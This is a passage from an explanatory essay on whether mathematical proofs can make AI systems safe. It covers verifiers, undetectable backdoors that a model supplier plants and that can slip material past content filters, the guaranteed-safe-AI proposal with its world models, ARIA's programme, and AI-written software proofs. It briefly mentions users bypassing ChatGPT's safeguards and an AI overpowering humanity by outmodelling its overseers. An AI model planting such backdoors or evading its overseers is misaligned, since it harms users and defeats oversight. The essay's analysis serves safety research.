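| 100 | 9 | 95 |
| 10,000 | 33 | 6,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 87 | 226,000 |

A carmaker with 100 detector updates would do well with a test that separates good updates from bad ones by 4 standard deviations. Scrivens reports separations below 0.1 in three physical systems, and a test with so little separation is hardly better than chance.

As an alternative, Scrivens proposes a sound verifier, meaning one that never accepts an unsafe change. Engineers start from parameters θ₀ that they have proved safe with a margin m, and prove that the system's behaviour changes by at most L per unit of change in the parameters. The verifier then accepts any new parameters within m/L of θ₀.

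The verifier takes the parameters as input, while the classifier in the theorem takes only overlapping features. Scrivens presents the result as a strict separation between classifiers and verifiers, but it depends on this difference in inputs, because a classifier given the parameters could accept exactly the same changes. The verifier also keeps the system near θ₀, so even infinitely many accepted changes may add up to little improvement unless engineers can verify a new starting point.

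In a test on GPT-2, an older language model with 124 million parameters, all 50 sampled changes within the allowed distance were safe, meaning only that a standard measure of the model's uncertainty about text stayed below twice its original value. The result isn't a proof, because Scrivens estimated L from samples and multiplied it by five. By the 3/n rule, 50 successes alone show only that at most 6% of such changes are unsafe, at 95% confidence.

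### Robust learning can take too long

Enough data may exist to learn a robust classifier even though no practical algorithm can find it. Bubeck, Lee, Price and Razenshteyn proved in 2019 that, for a broad range of tasks, if a robust classifier exists, a fairly small number of examples is enough to find one, though the search may take exponential time.

In one constructed task, a robust classifier exists and a simple linear rule is accurate on unaltered inputs, but no efficient statistical-query algorithm can learn a classifier that withstands even small changes to the inputs. Such algorithms learn only from approximate averages over the data, as many common training methods effectively do.

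Roughly, each input contains two clues to its label. One is easy to learn, but so faint that an attacker can reverse it with a tiny change to the input. The other is robust, but a learning algorithm would need exponentially many queries to find it, because it lies in hidden directions where the averages the algorithm can query are almost the same for both labels.

The theorem doesn't cover algorithms that use individual examples in other ways. Such algorithms can be much faster on some problems. For example, suppose a rule reports whether the sum of an unknown subset of bits is odd. This rule is very hard to learn from averages, but easy to find by solving equations if the data contain no errors. The theorem also uses an artificial task, so it doesn't show that pedestrian detection is hard to learn robustly, only that collecting more images won't necessarily make a detector robust.

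### Backdoors that nobody can find

A manufacturer that buys a trained model may be unable to detect a backdoor planted by the supplier. A backdoor is a hidden flaw that lets someone with a secret key change the model's answer by slightly altering the input. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in 2022 that if secure digital signatures exist, a supplier can add to any classifier a backdoor that no efficient procedure can detect by trying inputs. For some simple kinds of model, and under further cryptographic assumptions, even a buyer who has all the parameters and the training data cannot efficiently distinguish a backdoored model from one trained honestly.

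El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that a malicious party could use such a backdoor to get its material past a content filter or widely promoted by a recommender.

The theorem about models with visible parameters also limits verifiers. A sound verifier never certifies a backdoored model as robust. If it were also efficient and often certified honestly trained models of the same kind, anyone could use its verdicts to distinguish the two, which the theorem rules out. An efficient, sound verifier must therefore reject nearly all of the honestly trained models too. A buyer can still require a proof of robustness, but may have to choose a different kind of model to get one.

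Buyers can also train the model themselves, or sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan proved in 2024 that removal is possible if the correct answers follow certain simple mathematical rules. Suppose the correct answer f(x) is a linear function of x with f(0) = 0, in arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. To find f(x), the buyer picks a random r, runs the model on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second output from the first. Each input on its own is completely random, so an attacker who chooses x cannot steer either input toward the backdoor. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, the result is wrong at most 2% of the time, for every x. This method doesn't work for a pedestrian detector, because adding two camera images doesn't add their labels.

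### What the refuted hypothesis changes

Limits on computation often depend on unproved assumptions, and one of the most widely used turned out to be false in October 2026. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, there is some constant c > 0 for which solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm that, for every c > 0, takes fewer than 2^(cn) steps once n is large enough. OpenAI announced its own refutation on 26 October. AI models found both results, and both have formal versions in Lean.

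The hypothesis implied that every complete neural network verifier needs time exponential in the number of ReLUs on some networks. This followed because 3-SAT can be encoded as a network with only one ReLU per clause and a few per variable, and because, by a known lemma, the hypothesis implied that 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables and clauses together. The lower bound for verifiers is now unsupported, but it could still be true, because a faster algorithm for 3-SAT doesn't automatically give one for networks with continuous inputs.

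If the exponential time hypothesis were false, network verification would still be NP-complete, because the proof of NP-completeness doesn't use the hypothesis. P versus NP would also remain open. For every constant c > 0, there would be an algorithm that solves 3-SAT with n variables in 2^(cn) time, but the running times could still grow faster than any polynomial. Nobody has proved unconditionally that complete verifiers need exponential time, since such a proof would also show that P ≠ NP.

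The refutation doesn't affect the theorems from logic and statistics, which hold however fast computers are. It doesn't affect Bubeck and colleagues' result either, because that result covers only algorithms that use data in a restricted way. The backdoor theorems assume that no polynomial-time algorithm can break certain cryptography, and the new algorithms aren't known to run in polynomial time.

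The refutation also doesn't make verifiers faster in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is just an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which includes every input a computer could store.

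## Can a proof cover a whole AI system and its effects on the world?

A proof about a controller or a voting rule covers one component of a system. The behavior of the whole system is what harms or helps people, so a proof of safety has to include a description of the world in which the system acts. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes such proofs for AI systems in general, including systems more intelligent than humans.

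They argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

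The proposal has three components:

- The **world model** describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
- The **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable. It should reflect the risks that society accepts, ideally after public deliberation.
- The **verifier** produces evidence, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

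The world model is necessary because most harms are outcomes that the system's outputs only partly determine. "Brake whenever the detector reports a pedestrian" is a rule about outputs, and engineers can check it from the software alone. Whether the car follows the rule "Do not hit the pedestrian" also depends on the brakes, the road surface and the pedestrian's movements.

The AI system can be a network that nobody understands, as long as the verifier can establish that the system, or each of its outputs, meets the specification. The strongest result is a proof for all inputs. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept a sound upper limit on the probability of a violation. If neither is possible, they accept an estimate that converges to that limit with more computation.

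They grade world models from 0 to 5 and specifications from 0 to 7, by how much safety each approach would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Safety specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data | None |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges rate the system by intuition |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people have made | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI |
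| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Handwritten formal rules for a few tractable properties |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics | Formal logic, with neural networks to recognise some human concepts |
| 5 | None; the specification has to hold in every possible world | Formal rules that an AI wrote and people audited part by part |
| 6 | – | Handwritten formal rules for comprehensive safety |
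| 7 | – | Everything that people might want, in all contexts |

Proving that a feed never shows more than 3 dieting videos in any 20 requires no model of the world, because the rule concerns only the feed's output. To prove a limit on how much the feed harms its viewers, one would need a model of the viewers. One system can combine a rigorous model of its sensors with a much weaker model of the people around it.

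### When the world model is wrong

Suppose a verifier proves that the probability of harm is at most 10⁻⁶ if the world model is right, and the model is wrong with probability 10⁻³. In the worst case, every error in the model leads to harm. Then

P(harm) ≤ P(harm, if the model is right) + P(model is wrong) ≤ 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻³

Almost all of the total comes from the world model. A proof a thousand times stronger would hardly change it.

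Some errors in a world model are harmless. If only one in 100 leads to harm, the total falls to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, but engineers then need evidence for that fraction as well as for the model's error rate of 10⁻³. By the 3/n rule, supporting an error rate of 10⁻³ takes about 3,000 independent situations in which the model was right, and 10⁻⁶ would take 3 million. A proof about the world is therefore still subject to the limits of testing, because its world model has to be tested.

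Dalrymple and colleagues give a version for systems that run for many steps. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a proof that covers n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 10⁻⁶ and ten steps a second, this lower bound is 96.5% after an hour.

A small example shows where such a proof comes from. A car is 30 metres behind another vehicle and is trying to drop back. In a deliberately crude world model, the gap grows by 5 metres each second with probability 0.9 and shrinks by 5 metres with probability 0.1. The specification is that the gap never reaches zero. Let k be the gap in units of 5 metres, and let V(k) = (1/9)ᵏ. One second later, the average value of V is

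0.9 · (1/9)ᵏ⁺¹ + 0.1 · (1/9)ᵏ⁻¹ = (1/9)ᵏ

so V doesn't change on average. It is never negative, and it equals 1 in a collision. The probability of ever colliding therefore can't exceed V's starting value, (1/9)⁶, which is about 2 in a million. V is a certificate. Someone has to find it, which can be hard, but anyone can check it with a line of algebra.

If the gap really shrinks with probability 0.3, the probability of a collision is (3/7)⁶, or 0.6%. That is more than 3,000 times as high, and a reader couldn't detect the difference from the proof.

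A more cautious world model contains a range of possibilities, and the verifier has to prove the bound for all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this for human behaviour, which they doubt anyone can model both accurately and understandably. If the probability that the gap shrinks can be anything up to 0.3, and can change every second, the certificate V(k) = (3/7)ᵏ still works, but the car has to start 80 metres behind the other vehicle to keep the risk at 2 in a million. If the probability can be as high as 0.45, the car has to start 330 metres behind, so a model cautious enough to be safe from error can make a system useless.

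### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. ARIA's *Funded projects* puts the programme's funding at £59 million. The original plan, from early 2024, was to use advanced AI in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks the AI's outputs against a specification.

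The programme has since changed considerably. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme director's thesis (Ammann, May 2026), gives two reasons. AI progressed faster than expected, so ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained models for this work and moved its £18 million to software tools. International agreement on gatekeepers also became less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

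The tools are meant to let large numbers of AI agents write models, specifications and proofs for a small team of people to audit. Much of the early funding went to theory, including work at the University of Birmingham on certificates related to the V above, and at the University of Oxford on certifying AI agents. Several other theory projects have closed.

The first applications are in cybersecurity, where ARIA is still accepting proposals. Power grids, medical devices and clinical trials could come later. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

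Ammann reports no finished application. Her main evidence that the approach can work comes from an earlier American military programme. Its formally verified components, including the operating system core seL4, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real machines, including a crewed helicopter. This is good evidence for proofs about software, but much weaker evidence for a gatekeeper that has to predict what an AI's plan would do to an economy. Ammann's programme has since moved away from building such a gatekeeper.

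### AI has made software proofs much cheaper

Software proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a formal methods company.

The researchers started with existing fuzz tests, which run part of a library on many random inputs to see whether it crashes. They converted each test into a statement about all inputs, and Claude had to prove each statement. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on any input smaller than 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits.

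The proofs total about 180 million lines in Rocq, a proof checker. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives an average of about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines of proof per instruction. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library that reads structured text files, and prepared fixes.

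The guarantee has clear limits:

- It covers 239 entry points, the places where the fuzz tests call the libraries. Code that the tests never reach has no proof.
- It covers programs compiled for RISC-V, a processor design that is much less common than the x86 chips in most PCs and servers.
- It depends on a mathematical model of the processor and of the Linux operating system.
- A program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. One that ignored its input and stopped at once would pass.

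Work has begun on some of these limits. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers a complete x86 program running under Linux. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, implements the published standard, a much stronger property than not crashing.

Claude can also handle very long proofs in mathematics. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, a team of agents produced a proof of the theorem that the Lean proof checker accepted. The agents took just under two weeks and generated about six billion tokens (word fragments).

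Even when proofs are easy to produce, people still have to check what the proofs are about. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that the bottleneck has moved to specifications and models. Their company sells verification services, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but independent evidence also suggests it. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer fuzzed a verified version of zlib and found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that the program needs to run, which the proof didn't cover.

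Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties proved and the parts taken on trust. Earlier verified systems such as seL4 still had bugs, even though they went through extensive peer review and people built other verified systems on them. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold, which makes that kind of scrutiny much harder to keep up.

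### Why these proofs don't cover a learned model

A car's computer runs its pedestrian detector with ordinary code that multiplies inputs by parameters and adds up the results. Claude could probably prove that this code never crashes, and even that it computes f_θ(x) exactly, where x is the input and θ is the parameters. But the proof would hold for any θ, including random parameters that detect nothing. Everything the detector has learned is in θ, so the proof doesn't show that it can detect pedestrians.

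Ordinary programs are easier to prove things about than neural networks. A programmer who writes a loop usually has a reason to think it works, and a proof can follow that reason step by step. Training a network produces parameters but no such reason for a proof to follow. A network that detects pedestrians also has no specification to prove, because nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels. Better theorem provers may make proofs about networks easier, but they won't supply that definition.

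Proofs about the surrounding software are still useful, because an attacker who can take over a car's computer doesn't need to fool its detector. Proofs can also establish which model is running. In Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), a company commits to a particular model and then attaches to each response a cryptographic proof that this model produced it. A customer could then be sure that an answer came from the model covered by a safety certificate, but the proof would not make the answer safer.

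### Models that prove their own answers

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum train a model to give an answer along with a proof that the answer is correct, and an ordinary program checks the proof. In general, the program can send the model a series of queries before accepting or rejecting the answer.

One of their examples is the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Asked about 1,071 and 462, the model should answer 21 and add the numbers −3 and 7. The checker confirms that 21 divides both inputs and that

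−3 · 1,071 + 7 · 462 = 21

Any number that divides both inputs also divides the left side, and therefore divides 21. So no common divisor is larger than 21, and the answer is right.

This combines a worst-case guarantee with an average-case one. The checker never accepts a wrong answer, on any input or from any model, even one that someone has tampered with. The rate at which it accepts the model's proofs is guaranteed only on average over a distribution of inputs. If that distribution shifts, the model may prove fewer of its answers, and the system in effect abstains on the rest, but the answers that the checker accepts are still right.

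Amit and colleagues tested this on a small transformer. When trained on examples of complete proofs, the model proved its answer about 60% of the time. This rose to 96% when the examples also showed the intermediate steps of the calculation. About 99% of its answers were right in both cases, so proving an answer was harder to learn than giving one.

The method suits tasks where a computer can check whether an answer is right, such as mathematics, scheduling or writing software to a formal specification. It can't confirm that an image contains no pedestrian, because there is no program that checks this from the image. A proof could show that a recommender followed its ranking rule, but not that the viewer would be glad to have watched the video.

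### Can anyone model the world well enough?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson objects that proponents of guaranteed safe AI expect far more from mathematics than structural engineers do. Engineers use mathematical models to estimate the forces on a bridge and the tolerances it needs, while guaranteed safe AI would require strong proofs about the behaviour of AI in the physical world. A bridge has a known shape and stays in place, but an AI system may act through people, markets and living cells, whose exact state nobody can measure.

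Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection and gave three replies:

- A world model can include its own uncertainty, and the guarantee then weakens to match. This is right, but as the arithmetic above shows, the guarantee may become too weak to be worth having.
- An AI could only carry out a complicated plan to overpower humanity if the world were predictable enough for such plans to work. In that case, people could build accurate world models too. But an AI could have a better model of the world than its overseers do, and it can also do great damage by accident, which takes no accurate prediction at all.
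- Every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is the best of the three replies. Critics can attack a written assumption, and engineers can monitor whether it holds.

A monitor can detect an error in the model too late to prevent a collision. In the example of the car dropping back, a monitor could count how often the gap shrinks and raise an alarm at 20 times in 100 seconds. If the true probability were 0.3 instead of 0.1, the alarm would sound about 99% of the time, and if the model were right, there would be a false alarm only about 0.2% of the time. But a collision can happen after six seconds, so the monitor would protect later trips better than the one on which the model first failed.

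Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied to Dickson in the discussion below *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He cited experts who expected AI to match people with doctorates at proving theorems by 2026, and he believed this would make many uses in safety possible. The forecast about theorem proving was right and, if anything, too cautious. But Dickson's main objection still holds, because a better theorem prover doesn't measure the state of the world.

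The other half of the dispute is about defining harm. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that neither harm nor causation is easy to formalise in general. Specifying that a chatbot must never give harmful advice would require a very detailed model of the world, because the same advice can help one person and harm another. Forbidding only advice the chatbot "believes" is harmful would require a reliable way to find beliefs in a network's parameters.

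Critics add that a system that must satisfy every plausible definition of harm may end up doing nothing. Supporters acknowledge that risk and propose narrower tasks. For instance, the specification for a robot that installs solar panels could require it to avoid harming animals or damaging existing buildings, and to follow a fixed script when it talks to people. Such a robot could be valuable, but its specification wouldn't help with a general-purpose chatbot, whose whole function is to influence what people think and do.

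Some supporters have lowered their claims. The newsletter *Can we secure AI with formal methods* (2025) dropped its earlier name, "Progress in GSAI" (guaranteed safe AI), partly because "guarantee" doesn't suggest several imperfect layers of protection. It now concentrates on using formal methods to secure AI systems. ARIA has made a similar turn to cybersecurity.

David Manheim defended a narrow version in 2024, with self-driving cars as the example. A manufacturer would start with a verified operating system, add sensors with known failure rates, and prove that the car drives safely if the models of physics and traffic are right. Manheim doesn't claim that this would make AI in general safe. Most of the pieces exist for cars. seL4 is a verified operating system kernel, and the rule for following distance has a machine-checked proof. The weakest piece is the sensors' failure rate, because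 it has to include the errors of the learned detector that interprets their images, and a manufacturer can only measure that rate by testing.
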